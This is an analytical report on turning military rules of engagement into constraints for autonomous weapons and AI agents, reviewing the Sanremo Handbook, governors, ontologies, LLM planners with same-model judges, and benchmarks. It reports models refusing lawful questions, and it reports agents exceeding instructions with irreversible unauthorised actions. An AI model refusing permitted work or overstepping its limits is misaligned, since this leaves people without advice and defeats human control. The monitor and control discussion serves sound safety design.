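The main exception is a judgement that a person made in advance. A commander could decide, for example, that anything flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second is a missile. An airliner can fly that fast, but not normally that low. The decision is sound only while nothing else in the area fits the description, so somebody has to suspend it before friendly jets practise low flying nearby.

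Referral also takes time and a working radio link. A person has time to assess a motorboat five minutes away, but hardly any to assess a missile 20 seconds away. If the link fails, a crewless vessel sailing alone can hold its fire, at the risk of being sunk. A vessel protecting a troopship may not be able to hold its fire, so its commander would have to decide beforehand which threats it may engage without referral.

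Referring a decision to a human does not guarantee a good one. At Kunduz a colonel, his staff and the pilots all had time to think, and the pilots proposed a low pass as a safer option. An operator who sees ten passed checks and one open question may treat the question as a formality. The display should therefore show the source of each fact beside it. An operator who reads "civilians: none, according to one informant, through an interpreter" has a reason to ask for a low pass that "civilians: none" alone would not give.

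## What would be lost without the notes, annexes and guidance?

The numbered measures fill 32 of the Sanremo Handbook's 85 numbered pages. The rest is definitions, guidance, model documents and advice on planning. Short notes among the measures also change what some of them mean. A constraint set built only from the numbered sentences would leave all of this out. The measures, notes and guidance below come from the Sanremo Handbook, not from NATO, which has not published the notes and annexes to MC 362.

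### Notes that change a measure

Suppose a patrol can see enemy soldiers on a ridge and radios for mortar fire. Its profile permits attacks on them but includes no measure from Series 27, which covers indirect fire, meaning fire at a target that the person aiming cannot see. Under the note at the head of Series 27, only unobserved indirect fire needs a measure, so the mortars may fire because the patrol can see where the rounds land. Software that held only the numbered sentences would apply the general default and block the fire.

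An engineer could encode the note by giving each kind of fire its own default, but the note only lifts the ban on a method and doesn't authorise an attack on anyone. If the engineer stored "direct fire is permitted" as an ordinary permission, it would match every rifle shot, and a test that needs only one matching permission could let the patrol shoot at anybody. Observation can also fail after the order, for example if cloud covers the ridge, so the program would have to check the observer's view before each round. Somebody must decide whether a drone's camera counts as an observer, because the glossary doesn't cover this.

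Other notes add exceptions, steps or people:

| Measure | What its sentence does | What the note adds | Possible error without the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 C, with "the Force" in its slot | Permits deadly force to defend the Force | For self-defence, "the Force" includes its prisoners and detainees | Leaving prisoners undefended |
| 30 A | Permits attacks on declared hostile forces | Medical staff, chaplains and people out of the fight are protected | Attacking wounded soldiers |
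| 60 A | Prohibits warnings | Nothing in Series 60 prevents anyone from communicating a warning signal | Staying silent while a ferry sails into danger |
| 63 F | Permits all illumination systems | Users must take care not to blind drivers, pilots or a ship's bridge crew | Dazzling a helicopter pilot |
| 94 C | Permits pursuit of pirates into a coastal state's waters | The force should make every effort to get that state's consent first | Crossing the line without asking |
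| 133 B | Permits decoys and similar deception | Perfidy, such as a fake surrender, is always prohibited | Luring an enemy closer with a white flag |

The note about prisoners is the easiest to encode, because it only adds to a list. For 94 C, the software could wait until a person confirmed that the force had asked for consent, but a commander would have to set a time limit because "every effort" has no natural end. Protecting the wounded is much harder to encode, because a soldier lying still in a ditch may be hurt or taking cover.

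The note to Series 60 permits most of what 60 A prohibits. It is hard to tell which warnings are still prohibited, so a programmer would have to ask the drafter.

According to a note to Series 20, where there is no armed conflict, "some nations will only [use] deadly force only in self-defence". The note doesn't name these nations, so each government in the force would have to state its position before the software could apply the note. Without that information, the software would let every contingent use deadly force for the mission under 20 C, including troops whose own law forbids it.

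### Definitions that differ between countries

The Handbook's glossary defines 60 terms, which appear in italics in the text to show that they have a special meaning. If someone pastes the measures into a database as plain text, the italics disappear and the terms look like ordinary English.

The glossary, for example, defines "marking" as keeping contact with a target from a position that allows an immediate attack, and "shadowing" as only observing and keeping contact. If a profile permits shadowing under 62 B and prohibits marking under 62 C, an armed patrol vessel may follow a foreign warship but must stay far enough away that it could not attack at once. A program could enforce this by comparing the distance with the range of the vessel's own weapons. Without the glossary, "marking" could be mistaken for painting a target or recording its position, and the vessel might follow at close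 range with its gun ready, which the other captain could take for the start of an attack.

Some definitions also depend on the country. According to Cole and colleagues, the meaning of "cluster munition" varies with national policy and treaty obligations. Suppose two allies operate under 81 A, which prohibits these weapons, and both own a shell that releases two explosive submunitions. If only one of them classes the shell as a cluster munition, 81 A bans it for that ally but not for the other.

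The Handbook tells a country whose definition of indirect fire differs from the glossary's to publish its own definition with the ROE. A constraint set could likewise include a definition of every term, provided that each program read the definitions from the file instead of using ones built in by its manufacturer. The glossary is imprecise where the law is unsettled. For example, it defines outer space as beginning at the "undefined upper limit of national airspace".

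### Choosing the least harmful option

The Handbook's guidance on escalation of force requires comparing actions, but the constraint test examines one proposed action at a time. Under this guidance, people acting in self-defence should use the least harmful option available, partly to gain time in the hope of not having to kill anyone. The guidance lists six options: presence, warnings, soft physical pressure, hard physical pressure, non-lethal weapons such as batons, and lethal weapons.

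Suppose a crewless patrol vessel with a loudspeaker, a searchlight and a machine gun is protecting a troopship. A motorboat approaches, and an operator confirms that an attack is imminent. The permission for self-defence covers all three devices, so the test would return "permitted" if the weapons program proposed the gun first. To follow the guidance, the software would have to rank the options by harm and reject any option when a milder one would be enough. Ranking them is simple, but to judge whether the searchlight would turn the boat back, the software would have to predict how the boat's crew would react.

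A fixed sequence would cause a different error, because the guidance applies only when time and circumstances permit. A boat 300 metres away and moving at 20 metres a second would reach the troopship in 15 seconds. A program that spent five seconds on each step would complete only three by then. It could use the arrival time to work out how many steps to skip, but it would still need a rule for which ones. The vessel also cannot apply physical pressure as a guard can, so its designers should probably give it an option between a searchlight and a machine gun.

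The text is inconsistent on warning shots. Series 23 covers only warning shots outside self-defence, so 23 A should not affect a guard under attack. Yet the escalation guidance uses a ban on warning shots as an example of how ROE can remove milder options, while also saying that ROE do not limit self-defence. On one reading, a drafter who only wanted to stop shots across the bows of freighters could leave a guard with no option between shouting and shooting to kill. The drafter should state which reading applies, because otherwise the software will follow whichever one the programmer chose.

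### Political aims

Political leaders may add a plain-language account of what they want from a mission. Cole and colleagues say this account helps commanders respond as a situation develops, and that it may change along with the mission.

In the Handbook's fictional sanctions operation, higher authority refuses permission to enter Bravo's territorial sea because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy. A captain who knows the reason would probably stay well away from the boundary and avoid quarrels with Bravo's warships. Software given only the refusal could, without breaking any measure, patrol 50 metres outside the boundary all week with its radar pointed at the coast, which might wreck the talks.

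Staff could turn some of these aims into measures, using 53 A to set a minimum distance from Bravo's ships, 54 A to prohibit exercises near them and 61 A to prohibit harassment. These measures would work in the situations staff foresee. But if a Bravo patrol boat caught fire, the captain might see that helping its crew could also help the talks, while the software would have only the distance limit to go on.

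### The duty to ask

Commanders who find their ROE unclear or insufficient must immediately seek clarification from higher authority. The Handbook also requires them to request a change or clarification if they doubt that the ROE are suitable. Software can do part of this by referring an action to a human when a value is missing or two measures overlap, but it is much less likely to detect that a clear instruction is unsuitable.

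*Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) gives an example from the American invasion of Panama, which was fought under American rules, not Sanremo or NATO ones. An infantry company restoring order in the city of Colón received the instruction "Shoot all armed civilians". Taken literally, this covered a shopkeeper standing in his doorway with a shotgun to keep looters out. Apparently none of the soldiers killed anyone who carried a weapon for self-protection.

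A program that recognised weapons and uniforms would not have raised a query, because the shopkeeper had a gun and no uniform and so met every condition. Engineers could add a rule to refer any killing of a civilian to a human, but somebody would have to anticipate the problem, whereas the soldiers seem to have dealt with it on the street.

### What a soldier's card keeps

Soldiers already carry a compressed form of the ROE on pocket cards. The Handbook contains model cards for self-defence, peace operations and armed conflict.

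The sample profile for the sanctions operation has eight measures. If staff used the model peace operations card for a sailor in that force, the card would keep the three measures on self-defence and the protection of others, and would probably turn 20 C into a named task. It would omit the measures on warning shots, disabling fire, diversions and boarding, all the numbers, and the names of the commanders who retain two of the measures. These omissions are sensible because a sailor with a rifle does not decide whether to disable a freighter.

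The card also contains instructions that are not in any of the eight measures. It includes the words to shout before opening fire, and the sailor must fire only aimed shots, use no more force than the threat requires and take all reasonable precautions for bystanders. The back of the armed conflict card has a code of conduct, including orders not to attack people who surrender and to care for the wounded. The card therefore keeps much of the guidance and drops most of the measures, which is the opposite of what a literal constraint set would do.

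Condensing the rules onto a card can also make the card wrong. All three models open with "Nothing in your ROE limits your right to take action in self-defence". That is false if the profile contains 10 A with an exception, or 10 B, which permits only non-deadly force. A soldier who trusted the card could use force that the government had withheld.

Even an accurate card leaves much undecided, as two shootings in Mogadishu in February 1993 show. Martins reports that the same American rules applied to both and that the card allowed force against attacks or threats of attack. On 2 February, Gunnery Sergeant Harry Conde fired buckshot from a grenade launcher at two youths after one grabbed his sunglasses. He injured both, and a court-martial convicted him of assault.

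Two days later, a boy carrying what looked like a small box ran up to a truck that was stuck in a crowded market street. The boy ignored warnings and reached into the back, and Sergeant Walter Johnson shot and killed him. The investigating officer concluded that Johnson had acted appropriately, and the charges were dropped. The marines had received reports of adults giving grenades to children, so the box looked more dangerous to them than it would have if they had had only the card to go on.

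### Martins's case against ROE as legislation

Martins, a US Army lawyer, argues that armies treat ROE too much like statutes. In what he calls the "legislative model", authorities write rules, soldiers consult and interpret them, and prosecutors deal with those who break them. This suits a business executive deciding whether to claim a tax deduction, who can read the rules and call a lawyer first, but an 18-year-old at a checkpoint may have only a few seconds to decide. In the army Martins describes, a battalion is the smallest unit with a staff, and units below brigade level have no lawyer readily available.

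He wants to prevent both hesitation and excessive force. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries with contradictory ROE reacted hesitantly to a truck bomb, and 241 marines and sailors died. In Somalia in 1993, Specialist James Mowris killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and said he had been firing a warning shot as the ROE allowed. The court-martial that sentenced him for negligent homicide also criticised his superiors for failing to state the ROE clearly.

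Martins says that writing a rule does not by itself change what anyone does. Commanders also have many reasons to add rules and few to remove them. Different headquarters word the same rule differently, as he shows with four American units' instructions on self-defence. The 10th Mountain Division allowed deadly force against a clear demonstration of hostile intent. The 75th Ranger Regiment said that self-defence was never denied, but mentioned only soldiers who had been fired on. The 82nd Airborne Division counted a threat of imminent attack as a hostile act, and the 25th Infantry Division wrote that soldiers "will" defend themselves, which sounds like a duty.

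Martins thinks the variety among the four hampers understanding and training, though he sees nothing inherently wrong with any of them. He proposes standing rules that soldiers practise in realistic scenarios, with a fixed format for adding rules for a particular operation. He argues that soldiers under fire will fall back on what practice or powerful experience has taught them.

W. Hays Parks, an Army law-of-war specialist who read his draft, thought it contrasted riflemen and ships' captains too sharply. Parks pointed out that few ships have a lawyer aboard, and that frigate captains have also had to make fast decisions alone. The problem therefore seems to depend more on time and access to advice than on whether someone fights on land or at sea.

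The part about stress does not apply to machines. A program can check every measure in its profile in a fraction of a second, and it will not panic, forget the card or hesitate for fear of a court-martial. Martins reports at least six criminal cases in Somalia besides Conde's, and says soldiers came to expect a prosecution after every decision to fire. But the people who set the program's thresholds could still feel that fear. An engineer who expects more blame for a wrongful shot than for a lost ship will probably make the program cautious.

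Differences in wording matter more to software than to soldiers. A Ranger told that self-defence is never denied would probably not wait for the first bullet, but a program built from the next sentence would. The growing number of rules is also still a problem, because 20 measures form 190 pairs that could conflict and 40 form 780. A computer can search all of them quickly, but somebody has to decide what each conflict should mean.

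Martins's remedy would be a useful way to test machines. Engineers could run the software through the two Mogadishu shootings, the Colón instruction and hundreds of invented variations, and compare its answers with those of experienced officers. A correction would reach every vessel at once, whereas an army has to retrain each soldier. Passing the tests would still be weak evidence of how the software would behave in situations unlike any of them.

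### When programmers encode a law

Soldiers interpret ROE on the spot, but with software, programmers do much of the interpreting in advance. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, John Nelson and Woodrow Hartzog, examines how much programmers' choices can differ. Conti and Hartzog presented the paper at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

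Programs written to enforce a speed limit issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, even though speeding seems an ideal law to automate because it requires no judgement about the driver's intentions. Some of the difference came from how programmers counted a continuous stretch of speeding. If a sensor took one reading a second, for example, ten minutes above the limit could produce one ticket or 600. Programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with cruise control set to the limit, so a program without a margin would penalise a driver who was trying to obey.

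The experiment shows that measurable terms are not enough to make programs agree. It doesn't show how often engineers with legal advice would disagree about a profile, because the programmers had no legal training and worked on a single drive. Staff who draft a profile for one mission can also answer a programmer's questions, whereas the people who wrote an old traffic law usually can't.

The same kind of disagreement could arise over 57 E, which permits force against units that have entered an area and "failed to depart when warned". Suppose a trawler is one nautical mile inside the boundary and can make ten knots, so it needs six minutes to leave. One programmer implementing this rule allows two minutes after the warning, and another allows enough time for the trawler to reach the boundary. Even if the trawler turns round at once and heads straight out, the first program will class it as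 having failed to depart and permit force against it.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later and broader paper by the same four researchers, argues that code forces people to make decisions about context in advance, and that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would be lenient. It recommends that anyone automating one part of law enforcement preserve human judgement and slowness in another.

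ROE also rely on unstated restraint. A government can grant 20 C, a very broad permission for deadly force, because it expects a captain to use it rarely. A weapons program without that restraint may use the permissions in its profile too freely, whereas the risk with a traffic program that lacks discretion is that it punishes too many people.

Another problem with their remedy is that slowness, which protects a driver who wants to contest a ticket, could kill the crew of a troopship under missile attack. They also defend imperfect enforcement because citizens sometimes need to break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King did, but no government is likely to want its weapons to have that freedom.

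Some discretion can be written as a number. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, as Hartzog and colleagues note. A patrol vessel with a minimum distance of 500 metres could likewise plan to stay 550 metres away. This works because everyone agrees on the margin's purpose.

Civil rules also combine firm limits with looser advice. Britain's Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice, which a court may still take into account. The international Rules of the Air specify which of two converging aircraft gives way, but pilots remain responsible for avoiding a collision. A program that followed only the "must" rules, or only the right of way, would sometimes be dangerous even though it acted legally in most situations.

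The easiest way to protect a profile is probably to send worked examples with the measures. If the drafter of 57 E added an example stating that a trawler heading out at full speed has not failed to depart, both programmers could test their code against it before anyone sailed.

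## What has been built to hold machines to rules of engagement, and how well does it work?

Researchers have designed several systems that check a machine's actions against ROE or the law of armed conflict, and built a few of them. None appears to have used a real NATO profile, which NATO would classify, or to have encoded the Sanremo catalogue. Their rules come from the law of armed conflict, American doctrine or the designers themselves. Published test results are scarce, and the most detailed come from a simulated checkpoint where nobody ordered an attack.

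### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2008 Ron Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented a design for armed robots that would obey the laws of war and their ROE. He wanted robots to behave better than soldiers, who sometimes turn violent under the stress of combat. The best-known part of the design is the "ethical governor". According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine.

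The governor is separate from the software that chooses the robot's actions by matching what the sensors detect to possible responses. If a response involves lethal force, the governor checks it against constraints written in logic and drawn from the law of war and the ROE for the operation. It vetoes any response that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) points out that this check comes before the robot acts.

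Suppose the ROE prohibit attacks within 200 metres of a hospital and require a warning before any shot. If the robot's proposed target is a truck 150 metres from the hospital, the governor blocks the shot because of the prohibition. If the truck is a kilometre away but the robot hasn't given a warning, the governor blocks the shot because of the obligation. The governor can only further restrict the robot's actions, much as a NATO commander can narrow a grant but not widen it.

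Nallur explains why Arkin used constraints. A rule usually states what a robot may do in a given context, while a constraint states what must never happen. If the software satisfies a constraint, the robot is mathematically certain not to enter the forbidden state, and the software can also report which constraint blocked an action. But this certainty applies only to the situation as the software represents it, so if the map has a hospital in the wrong place, the robot may hit the hospital even though the proof is valid.

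*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly objects that a robot has to classify the people in front of it before it can apply any coded rule. It can't rely on a uniform or a rifle to do this, because a soldier who has laid down his weapon is entitled to protection and a civilian who takes part in the fighting may be a target. Nallur adds that Arkin's architecture does not specify how the software should decide whether an act is permissible, and that no known governor could determine whether a response is proportional.

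Arkin's design also included a component that lets the robot generate only ethical plans, and an "ethical adaptor" that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. His group later built a healthcare governor that monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. There seems to be no published figure for how often the military version would stop an unlawful shot or block a lawful one. Its influence comes mainly from the idea of a separate module with a veto, which several later designs share.

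### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission checker

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and two companies moved the check to an earlier point, before the vehicle leaves. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, describe how it works:

1. A planner writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language as a chart of goals, such as "search the area" or "take a sample".
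2. Each goal can lead to other goals through three exits, for success, for final failure, and for an ethical constraint that the vehicle is about to violate.
3. Software translates the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them.
4. Queries check whether each vehicle can carry out its goals and can recognise each looming violation. They also check that no route through the chart ends in a violation and that at least one might achieve the goals.
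5. Translators turn the mission into code in ordinary programming languages.

This system represents ROE as named constraints attached to goals. Suppose a patrol vessel's mission includes the goal "inspect the trawler" and a constraint against coming closer than 500 metres, with an exit to "stop and call the operator" if the constraint is violated. If the vessel has no radar and the planner has recorded this, the query shows that the vessel cannot recognise a violation, and the mission fails the check while the vessel is still in harbour. A constraint can also force the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

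The design copies how a crewed ship works. Its lowest level carries out simple orders such as "left rudder 30 degrees", the middle level handles tasks such as searching an area, and the top level corresponds to the captain. Brutzman and colleagues put most ethical control at the top because officers already know how to read a mission chart and take responsibility for it. Someone who approves a mission should be able to foresee what the robot will do, which is harder when approving thousands of lines of code.

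The main weakness is that the ontology contains the name of a constraint but not its meaning. Brutzman and colleagues leave the signs of an imminent violation to text and diagrams outside the model, and assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise them. A planner could therefore record that a vehicle can identify hostile intent, and the mission would pass the check, although no sensor can do this reliably. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, so the check would not cover whether a ban on warning shots overrides a broad permission to use force.

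The choice of logic also caused problems. The researchers abandoned an early version in Prolog, a logic programming language, because some queries might never have returned an answer. They then used OWL, a standard language for ontologies, which assumes that unstated facts may still be true. If a planner omits a goal's required exit, OWL may infer that the exit exists instead of reporting an error. It may also conclude that two vehicles with different names are the same vehicle. In 2022 they were looking at another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

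The work grew out of sea trials with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, and the group has a simulator for testing missions. But Brutzman and colleagues report no error rates for the compliance check and no trial in which officers tried to get a bad mission past it.

### Targeting law as formulas

The Naval Postgraduate School's ontology leaves out what a constraint means, the part lawyers would most like to see. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers tried to write down some of that meaning. They placed each legal test at the step where it belongs in the targeting cycle that NATO and the United States use. In that cycle, a commander analyses the goal, the targets and the available weapons, assigns a weapon, carries out the attack and assesses the result.

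For each possible attack D, their formulas use the expected military advantage, MA, and the incidental harm to civilians, IH. A threshold *p* marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.

- **Choice of target:** if MAₓ ≈ MAᵧ and IHₓ < IHᵧ, select Dₓ; otherwise select Dᵧ.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is legal if IH / MA ≤ *p*, and illegal if not.
- **Minimisation:** select the attack whose IH / MA is lower than that of every other option.

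Suppose *p* is 0.25, and staff expect an attack on a bridge to bring an advantage of 10 and cause harm of 2. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.2, which is below *p*, so the attack is legal. If a colleague estimates the advantage at 7, the ratio rises to about 0.29 and the same attack becomes illegal. No instrument can show which estimate is right, and the law doesn't specify *p*.

The minimisation formula can also favour the attack that kills more civilians. Suppose a small bomb would bring an advantage of 10 and kill two civilians, while a large one would bring an advantage of 40 and kill six. Both pass the proportionality test, but the formula selects the large bomb because its ratio of deaths to advantage is lower (0.15 against 0.2). Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law doesn't require commanders to give up too much military advantage to reduce harm. But a rule meant to minimise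 harm should probably not recommend the more harmful option without a person's approval.

The formula for choosing a target has a simpler fault. The legal rule behind it applies only when two targets offer a similar advantage. If the advantages differ, the formula still selects the second target, so swapping their order reverses the answer. A programmer would need to add a third result for cases where the rule does not apply.

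Kwik and colleagues describe a hypothetical system and take no position on whether it could be built. It would use machine learning to interpret the battlefield and explicit rules so that people could inspect its decisions. The system would repeat its tests until the attack could no longer be called back, and it could block a commander from using an inherently illegal weapon. It could skip the proportionality and minimisation tests where it expected no civilians, a shortcut that also weakens the Sanremo checklist.

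ROE are missing from the formulas because every country has its own. Kwik and colleagues expect each armed force to add its policies on top of the law. Some ROE would be easier to add than the law itself. For example, a ban on attacks likely to kill any civilian needs only IH, not MA or *p*.

### A language model with a rule list

Newer systems use large language models, which can take orders in ordinary English. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026) describes one built to run drones and ground robots at a military checkpoint with four gates. The checkpoint existed only in RoboDK, a robot simulator.

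The system has a file of 30 rules, each with a priority of critical, high or medium. Ten cover workflow, ten cover what each machine can do, and ten are ROE, numbered ROE-01 to ROE-10. The researchers wrote these rules themselves, so the numbers are neither NATO's nor Sanremo's. Six of the ROE are critical. For example, ROE-01 forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and ROE-10 requires the system to fall back on defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous.

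Unlike a profile, the list contains limits but no grants, so the system may do anything that no rule forbids, much as under the American default. The rules also have no fields for an area, an expiry date or the commander who approves an exception. ROE-06, for example, forbids pursuit outside the perimeter "without authorization" but doesn't specify who can give it.

When an operator types a command, a search program compares its wording with the rules and picks the three that match best. The language model receives these rules along with the machines' positions and status, and replies with a list of machines and commands in a fixed format. A second stage, the JudgeLLM, checks the plan against the rules before the machines move, and afterwards checks whether they followed the plan.

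Selecting only three rules can leave out the ones that matter most. In the researchers' example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the search finds an inspection procedure, ROE-02 on identifying people and ROE-07 on restricted zones. It misses ROE-01, so the model isn't given the ban on lethal force when it plans its response. The search ranks rules by similar wording and apparently doesn't use their priority levels. The command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", for example, shares no words with ROE-05, under which an operator's instructions cannot override safety or ROE. There are only 30 short rules, so the researchers could probably have given the model all of them every time.

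The judge is also less independent than it sounds, because it is the same language model with different instructions. Such a reviewer is most likely to miss errors that come from the model itself. If the model misunderstands "hostile intent" when it plans, it may well misunderstand it when it checks the plan. Still, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of language models that have to follow banking rules, found that a same-model reviewer improved compliance with no apparent downside.

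Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small open models. The table shows the percentage of commands that ended in success.

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Recovery of lost coverage | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
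| Command that breaks a rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These are "hybrid" scores, for which the judge decided whether each mission had succeeded, and each model in effect marked its own work. The study also has a strict score, which requires the machines to carry out every necessary action and obey every rule. LLaMA scored 80% on the hybrid score but 70% on the strict one, while Gemma scored 100% on both. If a model sent every machine to one gate and left the others unguarded, the mission failed on the strict score, but the judge could still accept it.

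Ten commands are too few to support much confidence in the results. The percentages are consistent with only one command testing an unknown vehicle and only one breaking a rule, in which case some of the 100% scores would come from a single answer. The researchers also report an F1 score of 0.95 for Gemma's mission outcomes. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1, so there was at least one error that the two success rates do not show.

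The whole process took between 4.17 seconds for Gemma and 6.79 seconds for Qwen, on a desktop computer without a graphics card. This is fast enough for moving a drone between gates, but it would use 28% to 45% of the time available against a motorboat 15 seconds from a troopship.

The experiment did little to test ROE on force, because none of the ten commands ordered an attack. The command that deliberately broke a rule ordered everything to the east gate, which conflicts with workflow rules about keeping a machine at each gate. The researchers did not run the system without the judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown. They acknowledge that the simulation had no sensor noise or hostile interference, and that an enemy might hide instructions in the system's input or tamper with its rules.

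### ROE as executable legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more ambitious design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It is meant for AI systems in general, but the paper includes a section on defence. An armed force would enter each autonomous machine in a legal register, link it to an accountable officer, and attach its orders as "smart legal instruments", which pair the ordinary text of an order with code that a computer can run.

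ROE, targeting directives and the commander's intent would become clauses in such instruments. A component called the legal interlock would check each action against these clauses before the machine acts, then allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named officer. These three outcomes correspond closely to "permitted", "prohibited" and "refer to a human" in a constraint set.

The design separates clauses that always give the same result for the same input, such as a limit on area or time, from clauses that need interpretation. The instrument would name in advance whether a person, a model or a combination interprets each clause of the second kind. Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and use software only to inform them.

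Several features match the way ROE work in an alliance:

- An officer could delegate authority to a subordinate machine but never give it more than the officer's own machine has.
- A clause could require two or more officers to approve a class of attack separately, each through their own system.
- Allied forces could record their national caveats in a shared contract, which the systems on both sides would apply.
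- The system would record who approved each action, under which version of the orders and on what data.

The most detailed example is a fictional exercise in which a search and rescue drone loses its radio link while flying in the mountains. Four clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the drone, and the chip blocks any manoeuvre that would break them. Two other clauses run at headquarters and are used to check the drone's records once the link returns. If headquarters cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation reaches the drone only when it reconnects. The plan therefore has to set limits at which its authority ends automatically. A NATO profile would need expiry dates to do this, and the Sanremo message format lacks them.

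Little of this is supported by evidence yet. Blycha and colleagues report that a version is running in simulations at a supercomputing facility to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but the results have not been published. Their claims about preventing failures are based on the design, and they leave the formal specification, the analysis of possible attacks and the measurements of speed to future work. They also leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They concede that an officer may approve an action without thinking, which the system would record but not prevent.

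*Policy Cards* (2025) offers a much simpler format for rules that software checks while an AI agent is running. One example card, for an assistant that plans a coalition's drone operations, denies autonomous use of weapons, sends every choice of target to a human and requires checks on the position of friendly forces. *Policy Cards* presents this as evidence that the format can handle the ROE of several countries. The example shows that the format has room for such rules, but because the card bans all autonomous attacks, it does not specify when to allow one, which is the difficult part of a profile.

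Civilian robotics has similar work. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules that pair a trigger with a required response and apply while the robot is operating. The rules govern how the robot reacts to a situation without changing its overall goals, just as ROE govern conduct without changing the mission.

### How well language models follow the rules

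Separate tests give some idea of how language models handle military rules supplied only as text. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, though stronger models were available by 2026.

These scores measure knowledge of rules more than the ability to apply them. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some models also refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered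 their safety filters. Such refusals could leave soldiers without advice when they need it most.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models what to do in 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Many involved a legal complication, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Where the law limited the choices, the models' recommendations complied with it in 31.0% to 92.0% of cases, depending on the model. Small models that could run on equipment in the field did worst. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers compressed models to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, but asking a model to write out its reasoning first improved compliance.

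This calls for caution about the checkpoint results, because all four models Solanki and colleagues used were small and ran at 4-bit precision. Gemma's perfect score on ten commands about gates may not carry over to a situation with human shields.

The choice of model can also change how many civilians a system puts in danger. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models that chose targets in simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. A government that replaced one with the other under the same ROE would in effect change its policy on civilian harm, probably without asking the people who approved the ROE profile.

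The same model can comply more or less often depending on how it receives the rules. In *The Harness Is the Model*, compliance with the banking rules varied by up to 11.5 percentage points between set-ups. The model that ranked first when a reviewer checked its answers came last when it had to search for the policy itself. The evidence for differences between models did not meet the usual statistical standard, but the result still counts against letting a search program decide which ROE the model sees. Every set-up also failed on rules that involved counting days. This is worrying for measures that expire on a certain date, although ordinary software can compare two dates without error.

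None of these studies tested a numbered profile with its amplifications and retained measures. They show how well models recall or apply general rules, and a profile adds details that may change overnight.

### Where to put the constraint

An engineer can check a mission before it starts, run a separate check during it, or give the ROE as text to the model that makes the decisions. The table compares these options.

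| | Before the mission | Separate check during it | Text given to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Naval Postgraduate School ontology | Arkin's governor, Autonomy Under Law | Solanki and colleagues' planner |
| Information available | The plan and forecasts | Current sensor data | The rules in the prompt and current data |
| Change to the ROE | Check the plan again | Load new constraints | Replace the text |
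| Main weakness | Events nobody foresaw | Wrong data or wrong classification | The model may misread or ignore the rule |

Sanremo measure 53 A might require an autonomous vessel to stay at least 500 metres from fishing vessels. A check before the mission can reject a route through known fishing grounds while there is still time to plan another. But trawlers move, and nobody can predict where each will be on the third day. During the mission, a separate check can compare the radar distance with the limit before every manoeuvre and stop the vessel regardless of the navigation program's commands.

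A language model with the same rule in its prompt will probably follow it most of the time, and might also detect something the number doesn't cover, such as a trawler on fire. But following the rule most of the time is a poor standard when software can check the limit exactly. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) ranks prompt instructions as the weakest control on an AI agent and containment by ordinary deterministic software as the strongest, because containment works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

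Blycha and colleagues note that AI agents already in use have sometimes exceeded their instructions and taken unauthorised, irreversible actions. A weapon should therefore not depend on a model following the ROE in its prompt.

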